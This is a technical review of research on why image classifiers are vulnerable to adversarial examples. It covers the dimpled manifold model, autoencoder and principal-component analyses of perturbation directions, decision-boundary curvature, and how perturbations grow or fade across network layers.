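The off-manifold account is incomplete without an explanation of why the decision boundary passes so close to natural images. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* proposes that training has two phases. In a fast clinging phase, the boundary moves close to the image manifold as a whole. In a slower dimpling phase, it then develops shallow bulges that put each training image on the correct side.

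The argument that the boundary clings to the image manifold starts from a randomly oriented boundary. If the boundary passes well above the manifold in some region, the network labels every image there as a cat. Training then pulls the boundary down towards the misclassified dogs, while the cats have little effect because they are already classified correctly. Where the boundary starts below the manifold, the cats are misclassified and training pulls it up. In both cases, the boundary moves closer to the images.

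Dimpling is easier when the network's confidence has a steep slope perpendicular to the manifold, because a shallow dimple is then enough to classify an image correctly and the boundary doesn't have to bend sharply between neighbouring images of different classes. The same slope puts an adversarial example a short distance from the image. The frozen-weights theorem explains how a small network can keep some perpendicular slope from its random initialization, whereas according to the dimpled manifold model, training creates the slope.

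Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel observed both phases in toy problems. They placed two classes of points on a line in a plane, or on a plane in three-dimensional space, and trained a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden units. The decision boundary approached the data within a few epochs (passes through the training set) and then bent around the individual points.

The boundary cannot be drawn in 3,072 dimensions, so the CIFAR-10 experiment tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50 during training. The distance fell rapidly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the two phases but is weak evidence for them. The distance was already quite small before training, as the theorems on random convolutional networks would suggest, and we cannot tell from a short distance whether the boundary runs alongside the manifold or cuts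 across it. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing the direction of the perturbations.

### The autoencoder measurements

To measure directions, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short code of k numbers and the other turns the code back into an image. They changed one number in an image's code slightly, decoded the result and recorded how the output image changed. Repeating this for every number in the code gave k directions, and they treated the span of these as the on-manifold directions near that image. They trained the autoencoder only on planes and cars for CIFAR-10, and only on goldfish and white sharks for ImageNet.

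They then computed L2 adversarial perturbations by repeated gradient steps, stopping as soon as the label changed. The norm ratio is the length of a perturbation divided by the length of its on-manifold part. The ratio expected for a random perturbation is √(D/k), and a higher ratio means the perturbation lies less along the manifold than a random one would. The shares of squared length in the table are approximate because they come from inverting and squaring the average ratios.

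| Dataset | k / D | Norm ratio | Ratio by chance | On-manifold share of squared length | Share by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 3.68 | 7 | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 5.5 | 6.48 | 3.3% | 2.4% |

Only the CIFAR-10 perturbations point away from the manifold more than random vectors do. On ImageNet they lie slightly closer to it than random vectors, and on MNIST the share of the perturbation along the manifold is almost four times what chance would give. The paper reports these baselines and suggests that MNIST differs because a linear classifier can handle it. It also correctly notes that any ratio above √2 means an angle of more than 45 degrees from the manifold, but a random vector easily exceeds that ratio too.

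The paper offers a second measurement as evidence that networks rely mainly on the off-manifold part of the perturbation. Adding only the on-manifold part produces 8% of the full change in the class scores on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet.

These percentages are small, but they add little information beyond the norm ratios. If the class scores are locally linear and the perturbation follows the gradient g, the on-manifold part changes the scores in proportion to ‖g_on‖² and the whole perturbation changes them in proportion to ‖g‖², so the on-manifold part's share of the class change equals its share of the squared length. The measured values of 8%, 4% and 2% are close to the 7.4%, 3.2% and 3.3% in the table. A gradient pointing in a random direction would give about 2%, 4% and 2%.

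In a third experiment, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel projected every step of the attack onto either the on-manifold or the off-manifold directions. The table gives the average L2 distance at which the label changed. The last column gives the factor from the semi-random noise formula, assuming a flat boundary and a random k-dimensional subspace.

| Dataset | Any direction | Off-manifold only | On-manifold only | On-manifold relative to any direction | Relative distance by chance |
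|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

An attack restricted to off-manifold directions needs a perturbation barely longer than an unrestricted attack does, while one restricted to on-manifold directions needs a perturbation several times as long. Random subspaces of the same dimensions would also produce this gap, because the off-manifold attack keeps at least 95% of the dimensions and the on-manifold attack keeps less than 5%. CIFAR-10 is again the only dataset where the on-manifold attack does worse than an attack restricted to a random subspace. That measurement is coarse, because the on-manifold attack used steps of length 1.2 and may have overshot the boundary by a large fraction of a step.

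The visual results are harder to attribute to chance. The on-manifold part of one MNIST perturbation changed an 8 in ways that would open its loops to make a 2. An on-manifold attack on a picture of a plane shortened its wings and coloured it to resemble a bird. Any vector projected onto an autoencoder's directions will look somewhat like a change between images, but not usually like a change towards the target class. Networks therefore respond to meaningful changes along the manifold, although these need to be larger.

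A defender of the off-manifold account can accept all these baselines and still consider a chance-level gradient a serious failure. Li, Cheng and colleagues observe in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds* (2020) that adding any function that is zero on the manifold to a classifier's output leaves its accuracy on natural images unchanged. An ideal classifier would therefore have no slope perpendicular to the manifold, whereas a chance-level gradient means that training has not suppressed this slope.

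The measurements are compatible with this weaker claim, but they give little support to the stronger claim that training makes the perpendicular directions unusually steep. The stronger claim would require a norm ratio well above chance, and the ratio exceeds chance only on CIFAR-10, by 14%.

### How far the autoencoder is from the images

These comparisons assume that the autoencoder's surface lies close to the images. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* reports that the average L2 distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.76 on ImageNet. The unrestricted attacks moved the images only 1.01, 0.30 and 0.149, respectively. The autoencoder's surface is therefore about 26 times as far from the image as the decision boundary on CIFAR-10, and about 260 times as far on ImageNet.

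A distance of 7.88 on a CIFAR-10 image corresponds to a typical error of about 36 in each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. The paper also reports mean squared errors that would imply much smaller distances, about 0.55 for CIFAR-10 and 3.9 for ImageNet. Even these smaller distances exceed the length of the adversarial perturbations.

A surface that misses the images by this much could still run parallel to the true manifold, but it may not. The autoencoder leaves out fine detail, so small changes in that detail count as off-manifold even if real images vary in that way, which inflates the off-manifold share. Random errors in the surface's orientation would instead push every measurement towards the chance baseline, and the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet ratios are not far from it. A better autoencoder could therefore reveal a real preference for either on-manifold or off-manifold directions.

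### Profiles along the principal components

Using principal components avoids having to choose an autoencoder. It also gives a complete profile of any perturbation, because the squared lengths of its projections onto all D components add up to its own squared length. For photographs, the leading components are mostly broad, smooth patterns, and the trailing ones are mostly fine and rapidly alternating.

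Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, reported that adversarial images put abnormal emphasis on the trailing principal components. They whitened each image by dividing its coefficient on each component by that coefficient's standard deviation across the dataset, then computed the variance of the last coefficients, starting from the 2,500th for CIFAR-10. This variance perfectly distinguished clean images from adversarial ones made with the fast gradient sign method. With an iterative attack, an adversarial CIFAR-10 image had the higher variance in 92.8% of random pairings with a clean image.

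Whitening magnifies whatever lies in directions where natural images hardly vary. Random noise of 10/255 per colour value, the step size of the one-step attack, would on average have the same squared length along every component, so dividing by the trailing components' tiny standard deviations would make their coefficients large too. On MNIST, the one-step adversarial images were more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. A likely reason is that some border pixels are black in nearly every digit, so the last components have almost no variance and any change to those pixels produces a huge coefficient.

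The detector therefore shows that adversarial images contain something natural images lack, but random noise would probably trigger it too. Hendrycks and Gimpel report no test with noise. Their more specific result is that when the attack was constrained to keep the variance within the normal range, it failed on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried and on every MNIST digit.

Li and colleagues measured the profile without whitening. For each image, they computed the gradient of the loss and summed its squared length over the leading d components. They did this for two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a DenseNet and a Wide-ResNet, and found that the shortest L2 perturbations had almost the same profile as the gradients. Subtracting the reported cumulative figures from one another gives the shares in three bands of components.

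| Components | Variance of the images | Share by chance | DenseNet gradient | Wide-ResNet gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | 96.85% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| 301–800 | 2.55% | 16.3% | 23.3% | 29.6% |
| 801–3,072 | 0.60% | 74.0% | 72.7% | 64.8% |

Li and colleagues use the term "gradient leaking" for the gradient's small share in the leading components. The comparison with chance supports this finding for the first 300 components, where the gradient has only about half the share a random vector would have. Most of the missing share is in components 301 to 800, where the gradient has 1.4 to 1.8 times its chance share, so these CIFAR-10 networks are most sensitive, per dimension, to the middle of the spectrum. In the last 2,272 components, where natural images vary least, the gradient has slightly less than its chance share.

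This resembles what a classifier would learn from faint but reliable patterns. Slope left over at random would instead be spread evenly or concentrated where the data constrain the classifier least. If two classes differ slightly along a component in which images otherwise vary little, the difference is easy to detect, and a large weight on that component improves accuracy. Components further down the spectrum may carry too little class information to be worth learning. Li and colleagues also attribute the leaking to small-scale features that correlate with the labels, and they note that this agrees with Ilyas and colleagues.

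On ImageNet, by contrast, the gradient lies more in the leading components than chance would predict. Li and colleagues report that 400, 1,241 and 6,351 components capture 90%, 95% and 99% of the variance. In four ordinarily trained networks, the first 400 components contained between 1.1% and 2.1% of the gradient's squared length. That is several times the 0.27% expected by chance for a 224 by 224 colour image, although it looks like severe leaking compared with the 90% for images. The first 6,351 components contained 33% to 63% of the gradient's squared length, against 4.2% expected by chance. These chance levels would be lower for larger input images.

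Typical adversarial perturbations on ImageNet therefore lie much closer to the subspace of natural variation than random noise does. By the flat-boundary estimate, an attacker restricted to those 6,351 components would need a perturbation 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as the shortest unrestricted one, compared with 4.9 times for a random subspace of the same size. Calling them off-manifold noise is misleading, even though most of their length lies outside the first 1,241 components.

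The profile also changes during training. Before training, the CIFAR-10 gradients had little of their length in the leading components. This share peaked after the first epoch and then declined. Li and colleagues infer that networks learn large-scale patterns first and small-scale ones later. The timing does not fit easily with the dimpled manifold model, in which early clinging should already turn the gradient perpendicular to the manifold. Most of the turn away from the leading components happened later, when, according to the model, the dimples were forming.

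### Training without the trailing components

Li and colleagues also altered the data, which is a better test than a profile alone. They projected the training images onto their leading 800 or 300 components, trained new networks on the results, and attacked those networks on unprojected test images. The gradient shares in the table are for the first 300 components.

| DenseNet trained on | Test error | Mean distance to boundary (L2) | Gradient share in first 300 |
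|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 5.92% | 0.090 | 4.0% |
| Leading 800 components | 6.97% | 0.160 | 24.4% |
| Leading 300 components | 11.71% | 0.256 | 71.3% |

Projecting the training images onto 300 components moved the boundary almost three times as far away. Under the simplest off-manifold account, it should have moved closer, because the projection leaves 2,772 directions in which the images do not vary at all, and the network's slope in those directions should be unconstrained. Combining the average gradient lengths with these shares suggests that the slope outside the first 300 components fell to about a sixth of its former value, while the slope within them stayed roughly the same.

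Most of the slope in the trailing directions must therefore have come from something in the original images, such as faint patterns that help predict the class. When Li and colleagues removed the patterns, the network lost some accuracy and much of its vulnerability. The factor of six is only a rough estimate, because the gradient of the loss also depends on how confident a network is. The change in distance to the boundary does not have this problem.

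Robustness depends on more than the direction of the gradient. A network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, had 41.6% of its gradient in the first 300 components, less than the network trained on projected images, but its boundary was much farther away, at an average distance of 0.664. Its gradient was about one eighth as long, so adversarial training had reduced the sensitivity within the leading components as well.

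The 41.6% is still about four times the chance share, whereas the ordinary DenseNet's share is less than half the chance share. The dimpled manifold model predicts this change if adversarial training deepens the dimples, because the perpendicular route to the boundary then gets longer, the on-manifold route stays about the same, and the gradient turns towards the manifold. The predictive-feature account also predicts it, because a network that can no longer use faint patterns has to rely on larger ones.

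### What principal components leave out

These results assume that high variance is a sign that a direction lies on the manifold. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) gives a case where this assumption fails. Two classes differ only in their first coordinate, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and every other coordinate is random noise. If the noise is much larger than 1, the leading component points along the noise and contains no information about the class. The only direction that separates the classes then counts as a minor one.

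Mouton's measurements suggest that natural image datasets are not usually that extreme. Mouton measured the distance to the boundary within selected components and tested how well it predicted which networks would classify new images accurately. For two groups of networks, one of them trained on CIFAR-10, Mouton confined the search to ten consecutive components at a time. Distances along the leading components were the best predictors, and accuracy of prediction soon fell for later components. On most of the tasks used to tune the method, two to five components were enough.

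Beyond roughly the 1,000th component, the measured distance grew, and it became harder for the search to reach the boundary without pushing colour values out of range. An attacker therefore gains little from using only ten trailing components at a time, which is consistent with the modest share of the gradient in the last band of Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 profile. The trailing components matter mainly because an unrestricted attack can combine the small effects of thousands of them.

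Mouton also compared the boundary points by eye. Those found without restrictions looked identical to the original images, while those found along the leading components were visibly altered. Parts of CIFAR-10 images were blacked out or recoloured, and a faint shoe appeared in a picture of trousers whose label changed to ankle boot.

A flat space fits a curved manifold badly, so some of the gradient in components 301 to 800 may also be on-manifold. The profiles measure sensitivity to coarse and fine image content quite directly, but they are weaker evidence of whether a perturbation leaves the manifold.

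### Directions in which the boundary bends

Another approach takes its reference subspace from the network instead of the data. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for directions in which the decision boundary bends strongly near many images, and collected 200 of them in each of two networks. Near natural images, the boundary was close to flat in most other directions.

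Adversarial perturbations had 0.64 of their length in this subspace in one network and 0.60 in the other, compared with 0.25 for random noise. The noise figure matches chance for a 32 by 32 colour image, because √(200/3,072) is 0.255. In squared length, the shared directions contain 41% and 36% of the adversarial perturbations, about six times the 6.5% expected by chance. These results depart from chance much more clearly than any of the norm ratios from the autoencoders.

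Fawzi and colleagues also found that differences between natural images fall mostly outside the subspace. Most of a random vector does too, with only 0.25 of its length inside. The finding therefore supports the off-manifold account, in which the network is vulnerable in directions unrelated to natural images, only to the extent that the natural differences have less than 0.25 of their length inside.

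Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* They moved images along directions of this kind and found that particular directions tend to be associated with particular classes. Within the subspaces these directions span, accuracy and vulnerability were closely linked. They concluded that a network is most vulnerable in the directions it uses to classify images.

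The two findings can both be true because Fawzi and colleagues measured how much of the variation between images lies in the subspace, while Jetley, Lord and Torr measured how much of the network's decision depends on it. A small part of the variation can determine most of the decision. For example, if two CIFAR-10 images are 15 apart in L2 distance and only 5% of that length lies in the shared directions, that part is 0.75 long, more than twice the 0.30 that an unrestricted attack needed in the dimpled manifold experiments.

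Researchers still disagree about why the network is steep in these directions. If natural images carry class information along them, the directions are predictive features with a small scale, and calling them off-manifold is inaccurate. If natural images carry none, the directions' influence on accuracy is hard to explain. Jetley, Lord and Torr's result and Li and colleagues' experiment with training on projected images both favour the first reading. But neither result covers the whole perturbation, since about 60% of its squared length lay outside the 200 shared directions.

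### Fifty perpendicular directions per image

All the studies above describe perturbations relative to a subspace chosen in advance. Paiton and colleagues instead use an attack that builds the subspace separately for each image. The attack minimises a weighted sum of the length of a perturbation δ and the inverse of the loss, under three constraints: the perturbed image must get a wrong label, every colour value must stay between 0 and 1, and δ must be exactly perpendicular to every direction already found for that image.

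The last constraint corrects an error in earlier studies that counted adversarial directions. Those studies constructed perpendicular vectors and then clipped out-of-range pixel values, which changes the angles between them. When Paiton's team repeated the clipping on 100 MNIST images, no pair of vectors stayed perpendicular.

The attack reached its limit of 50 directions for all 100 CIFAR-10 images. Paiton and colleagues report the remaining accuracy at several perturbation lengths for each of the first ten directions. Comparing this with the accuracy on clean images gives the proportion of images whose label changes within each distance. The figures are for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially with perturbations of L2 size 0.5.

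| Training | L2 distance | Label changes along the first direction | Along the tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46% | 12% |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98% | 89% |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28% | 4% |
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 60% | 19% |
| Adversarial | 2.0 | 97% | 81% |

For most images, the ordinary network's decision boundary is within 0.25 of the image in at least ten perpendicular directions. The distance to the boundary grows fastest over the first few directions, then more slowly. Adversarial training moves the boundary several times farther away without removing this pattern.

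If the first direction led exactly to the nearest point of a flat boundary, no perpendicular direction would reach that boundary. The boundaries with the other eight classes could supply at most eight more directions. Fifty directions therefore require a curved boundary, unless the attack repeatedly missed the nearest point by a wide margin.

Paiton and colleagues searched the space between these directions along 100 random directions within each subspace. In some cases the boundary was much farther away between the axes than along them. Their figures include only boundary points that are valid images. For the ordinary network, as few as 40% of the sampled directions met this condition. The excluded points probably tend to be farther away, so the typical distance within a subspace may be larger than reported.

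They measured curvature separately, on 50 images and the first ten directions for each. Measuring curvature requires a smooth boundary, so they trained networks with a smooth activation function in place of ReLU. At each boundary point they calculated the principal curvatures, which measure how strongly the boundary bends along mutually perpendicular directions within it. Positive values mean the boundary bends around the image, and negative values mean it bends away.

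Every boundary point had curvature of both signs. In ordinary networks, the average curvature near natural images tended to be negative, so the boundary does not simply wrap around an image. The boundary can still be close to the image in many perpendicular directions if other parts of it, often leading to different classes, pass nearby.

The decision boundary bent much more within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones. This fits the shared curved directions found in 2017 and helps explain why the square-root law predicted distances in random subspaces so well. A random subspace mostly misses the directions in which the boundary bends, so the boundary is nearly flat within it. Attacks search the directions in which treating the boundary as flat is least accurate.

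Adversarial training made the decision boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. This effect was smaller in random subspaces, where there was less curvature to remove. Adversarial training also made the wrong labels around an image more evenly distributed for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50. The effect was weaker in the larger WideResNet-70-16, where it appeared in six classes.

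This result makes it less likely that adversarial training only deepens existing dimples, since the trained network confuses images with a different mix of classes. The idea is still possible, because dimples that deepen unevenly could also change which class is nearest.

Distances and curvatures differed little between the two architectures under ordinary training. After adversarial training, the WideResNet had a more distant boundary than the ResNet-50, but the gap was small compared with the effect of adversarial training.

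The decision boundary is close in far fewer directions around an MNIST digit than around a CIFAR-10 photograph. The attack found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits. In the ordinary network, a perturbation of length 2 changed the label of 98% of digits along the first direction but only about 15% along the fifth. Many MNIST pixels are already fully black or white, so they can only get lighter or only get darker, which restricts the attack. Paiton and colleagues still describe the overall trends on the two datasets as consistent.

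## How perturbations shrink or grow from layer to layer

A deep network computes dozens of representations between the image and the label, and each layer stretches some directions and shrinks others. Measurements in pixel space don't capture these intermediate changes. Following a perturbation through the layers can show where a faint change becomes large and where random noise of the same initial length fades.

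### Gain

Let z_l(x) be the representation of an image x at layer l, with z₀(x) = x, and let D_l be the typical distance between the representations of two natural images at that layer. The gain of a perturbation r at layer l is

gain_l(r) = ( ‖z_l(x + r) − z_l(x)‖ / D_l ) ÷ ( ‖r‖ / D₀ ).

A gain of 1 means that the perturbation is as large at layer l as at the input, relative to the differences between images. Suppose two CIFAR-10 images are typically 15 apart and an adversarial perturbation has length 0.30, or 2% of that distance. With a gain of 10, the perturbation would move the representation at layer l by 20% of the typical distance between the representations of two images. With a gain of 50, it would move the representation about as far as replacing the image with a different one.

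Raw lengths can't be used instead, because the scale of a layer is arbitrary. In a ReLU network, we can multiply one layer's weights and biases by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10 without changing any class score. The perturbation's raw length at the first layer's output and D_l both grow tenfold, so the gain stays the same.

Some studies divide by the length of the representation instead of by D_l. This also removes the arbitrary scale, but it can mislead when the representations of all images share a large component, which is likely after a ReLU because its outputs are never negative. Suppose the shared component has length 10, and each image adds its own component of length 1, perpendicular to the shared one and to those of the other images. Each representation then has a length of about 10.05, but any two are only 1.41 apart. A displacement of length 1 is about 10% of a representation's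 length but 71% of the distance between two images. If the shared component grows with depth, the first percentage falls even when the perturbation is no less harmful.

### The layer Jacobian and a ten-layer example

For a small perturbation, each layer responds almost linearly:

z_l(x + r) ≈ z_l(x) + J_l r.

The entries of the layer Jacobian J_l are the rates at which each activation at layer l changes with each colour value of the input. A singular value decomposition of J_l gives perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … that J_l maps to perpendicular output directions, scaling each vᵢ by the singular value σᵢ. The gain along vᵢ is therefore gᵢ = σᵢ D₀/D_l.

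If a perturbation of length 1 has components cᵢ along these directions, its squared gain is the sum of cᵢ²gᵢ². The worst perturbation puts all its length on the direction with the largest gain, g_max. For a random perturbation in d dimensions, each cᵢ² averages 1/d, so the root-mean-square gain is √(Σgᵢ²/d). The worst gain exceeds the random one by a factor of

√(d/s), where s = Σgᵢ²/g_max².

The quantity s is the stable rank of the Jacobian, roughly the number of directions whose gains are comparable to the largest. A linear classifier with a single output has s = 1, which gives the factor of √d in the square-root law.

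A hypothetical network with ten layers and 1,000 input dimensions shows how much the two gains can differ. Natural images vary along 30 directions, which have a gain of 1 in every layer. Each layer halves perturbations along 969 of the off-manifold directions and multiplies those along the remaining one by 1.2.

| After layer | 30 natural directions | 969 off-manifold directions | 1 off-manifold direction | Random perturbation (root mean square) |
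|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.73 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.031 | 2.49 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.001 | 6.19 | 0.26 |

Random perturbations end with an average gain of about 0.26, and the worst perturbation ends with about 6.2. At layer 10, the squared gains add up to 68.3. The natural directions contribute 30 of this, the growing direction 38.3, and the other 969 directions together less than 0.001. A single random draw typically has a slightly lower gain, about 0.22, because the few draws that line up with the growing direction raise the average.

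Tests with noise would suggest that this network suppresses off-manifold changes, which is true for 969 of the 970 off-manifold directions. The network is still fragile because perturbations in the remaining direction grow by 20% at each layer, which would be hard to notice at any single layer. Evidence that noise fades with depth, or that a network compresses nearly all off-manifold directions, therefore cannot refute the off-manifold account of adversarial examples.

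The example assumes that each layer stretches the same direction as the layer before it. In a real network, a layer's most stretched output may point in a direction that the next layer shrinks, so the product of all the layers' largest stretch factors is only an upper limit on the worst gain. An attack searches for the input direction that works best across all the layers together. The Jacobian also differs from image to image, and it describes only small perturbations.

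### Random noise fades

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, found that Gaussian noise shrank rapidly relative to the activations as it moved up through VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 to 92.45% validation accuracy, then added noise to the input of one layer, scaled to 10% of that input's length. At every later layer they recorded the relative error, which is the length of the change in the activations divided by the length of the undisturbed activations. They repeated this from different starting layers.

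The explanation lies in how the layers treat their usual inputs. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix M, Arora and colleagues define noise sensitivity as the average squared relative error when the noise has a standard deviation of ‖x‖ in every coordinate. They prove that it equals

ψ = ‖M‖_F² ‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖²,

where ‖M‖_F² is the sum of the squared singular values of M, and that ψ is never smaller than the stable rank of M. It reaches this minimum when x lies along the direction that M stretches most.

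Noise of that strength is about √h times as long as an input with h coordinates. Rescaling it to a fraction ε of the input's length gives a relative error of about ε√(ψ/h) at the output. With 512 coordinates and ψ = 50, noise at 10% of the input's length produces a relative error of about 3.1% after one layer. The relative error shrinks because the input lies along directions that the layer stretches strongly, while the noise spreads evenly over all 512 directions and loses most of its length in the weakly stretched ones. A perturbation along the most stretched direction avoids this loss, and if the input also lies along that direction, a 10% perturbation remains at 10%.

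Training is responsible for much of this. Arora and colleagues found that the trained VGG-19 was far less sensitive to noise than a randomly initialised copy, especially from the eighth layer upwards. They also trained AlexNet twice on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with shuffled ones. Both versions fitted their training labels perfectly, but the one trained on true labels was less sensitive to noise and reached 77.22% validation accuracy, compared with 9.86% for the other. Noise suppression therefore seems to accompany learning patterns that many images share, which are less useful for memorising arbitrary labels.

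The experiments were designed to explain why networks generalise to new images, so they include no attacks. The relative error is measured against the length of the activations, so it isn't a gain. Some of its decline could come from growth in the common part of the activations.

### Adversarial perturbations grow

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) compared how adversarial and random perturbations of ImageNet photographs affect Inception v3. At each layer, they divided the size of the change in the activations by the size of the clean activations. They averaged this ratio over 30 adversarial images, made by a four-step attack with a budget of 16/255 per colour value, and did the same for images with Gaussian noise. The ratio for adversarial images grew with depth, and at the top layer it was much larger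 than the ratio for noisy images.

Liao and colleagues found this while investigating why a denoiser had failed. A denoiser is a second network meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. They trained two designs, an autoencoder and a U-net, to minimise the remaining pixel error. The U-net has extra connections that let fine detail through. They then trained the U-net again to minimise the error in the classifier's scores instead. The table gives results for attacks on the classifier at a budget of 16/255. These attacks did not account for the denoiser, so the last row doesn't show that this defence would hold against an attacker who knew about it.

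| Denoiser | Remaining pixel error | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 14.4% | 76.7% |
| Autoencoder, trained on pixels | 0.0360 | 36.7% | 58.3% |
| U-net, trained on pixels | 0.0164 | 13.8% | 75.3% |
| U-net, trained on class scores | Larger than with no denoiser | 69.2% | 76.2% |

The pixel-trained U-net removed 62% of the pixel error without reducing the attack's damage. The remaining error grew from layer to layer and was close to the original attack by the final layer. The score-trained U-net's output was further from the clean image than the attacked image was, but its displacement at the final layer was close to that of random noise.

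The U-net may have failed because the attack was so strong. A perturbation of 16/255 is far longer than the shortest one that changes an ImageNet label, so 38% of it may still be enough to change the label. But size alone is a poor explanation for the autoencoder's result, because the autoencoder left more than twice as much pixel error as the U-net and still restored more accuracy. Its error was the same on clean images, so most of that error must be lost detail and not leftover attack. The last row shows most clearly that a long perturbation in low-gain directions does less harm than a shorter one in high-gain directions.

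The sample is small, and the perturbations are again measured relative to the size of the activations. But dividing by that size affects both curves equally, so it cannot explain why the adversarial curve ends so far above the noise curve.

An attack may also do damage by reducing how much of the image's own content passes from one layer to the next. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on three models that describe images in words. The attacks tended to shift internal representations towards the directions that the next layer's weight matrix almost erases, those with the smallest singular values, even when the attack's objective did not include this shift. Adding the shift to the objective made the descriptions worse. On one model, a standard measure of similarity to the original description fell by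 8% to 20% more than under the best rival attack, but on another the extra loss was at most 0.8%. All three models use transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and have no sliding filters, so the finding may not carry over to convolutional networks.

### Clouds of perturbed images

Researchers can follow a cloud of perturbed copies of the same image instead of a single perturbation. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) did this in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, using 100 ImageNet photographs and 50 perturbed copies of each. They made each copy by starting at a random point within the allowed perturbation size and taking one gradient-sign step. At each layer they measured the cloud's width, defined as R√D, where R is the cloud's radius and D is its number of dimensions. They estimated both from how hard the clouds are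 to separate with flat boundaries.

The study compared three kinds of ResNet-50: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training at a budget of 4/255, and one whose first layers were replaced with a model of the primate visual cortex. The cortex model adds new random noise to its responses each time it processes an image.

At a budget of 8/255, the clouds grew wider with depth in the ordinary network. In the adversarially trained network, their width stayed fairly stable, so a small neighbourhood of the image stayed small at later layers. We would expect this if adversarial training lowers the largest gains.

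The noisy network was also more robust than the ordinary one, even though its clouds widened. Its protection comes instead from its random front end, which produces a cloud of representations even for an unperturbed image. Dapello and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell the clean cloud from the adversarial one at the noisy layer and found that the two overlap when the attack is weak. A weak attack therefore produces activations that the later layers already receive for the clean image. More noise hides stronger attacks, but it also makes images of different classes overlap, which lowers accuracy on clean images.

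Dapello and colleagues repeated many of the measurements with random perturbations within the same budget and reported similar results. They needed this control because the main comparison used each network's own adversarial images, which differ between networks. The control shows that the contrast between the networks does not depend on those images, though random and adversarial clouds may still differ in width.

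Still, if random clouds also widen in an ordinary ResNet-50, that seems to conflict with the fading noise in VGG-19. The two measures differ, though, because width combines size with dimension and relative error does not. The perturbations in the clouds are also very large. A change of 8/255 in every colour value of a 224 by 224 image has an L2 length of 12.2, about 80 times the 0.149 that an unrestricted attack needed on ImageNet in the dimpled manifold experiments. The Jacobian is probably a poor approximation at that length, and the clouds are weak evidence about the gain of the shortest attacks.

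### Noise compared with smooth deformations

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, used the reference distance that the definition of gain requires. For random noise η of fixed length, they computed

G = average ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖² / average ‖f(x) − f(z)‖²,

where f is the network's output and x and z are test images. Apart from the fixed length of the noise at the input, G is the squared gain at the last layer.

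They computed the same ratio, D, for smooth deformations. A deformation shifts each point of the picture slightly, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched unevenly inside a fixed frame. They generated these shifts at random, with a typical displacement of one pixel, and matched the noise to the average L2 length of the resulting change, so the ratio R = D/G compares perturbations of equal length. Smooth deformations produce other plausible photographs, so they are a good stand-in for some on-manifold directions, while noise is almost entirely off-manifold.

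Before training, R was close to 1 at every layer. After training, R was between about 0.01 and 0.1 for modern networks on four datasets, so a deformation moved the output only about a tenth to a third as far as noise of the same length. R decreased steadily with depth in the hidden layers, so no single layer accounts for the drop.

The result doesn't fit the ten-layer example, in which every natural direction keeps its gain and nearly every other direction loses it. A trained network also suppresses natural variation that is irrelevant to the class, and can suppress it more strongly than noise. A better description would separate the on-manifold directions that distinguish classes from those that do not.

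Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, test error was about 0.2√R, and the two quantities had a correlation of 0.97 on logarithmic scales. By this formula, a network with R = 0.01 would misclassify about 2% of test images. Less capable networks did not learn the same stability. In a fully connected network, R rose during training. In LeNet, an early convolutional network, R fell only to about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets.

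Petrini and colleagues then varied the number of training images. Beyond about 1,000 images, R fell as the training set grew. G increased with more data on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 for both architectures they tested, which means that more training data made the networks more sensitive to random noise. D rose in some cases and fell in others, so greater stability to deformations does not consistently explain the fall in R.

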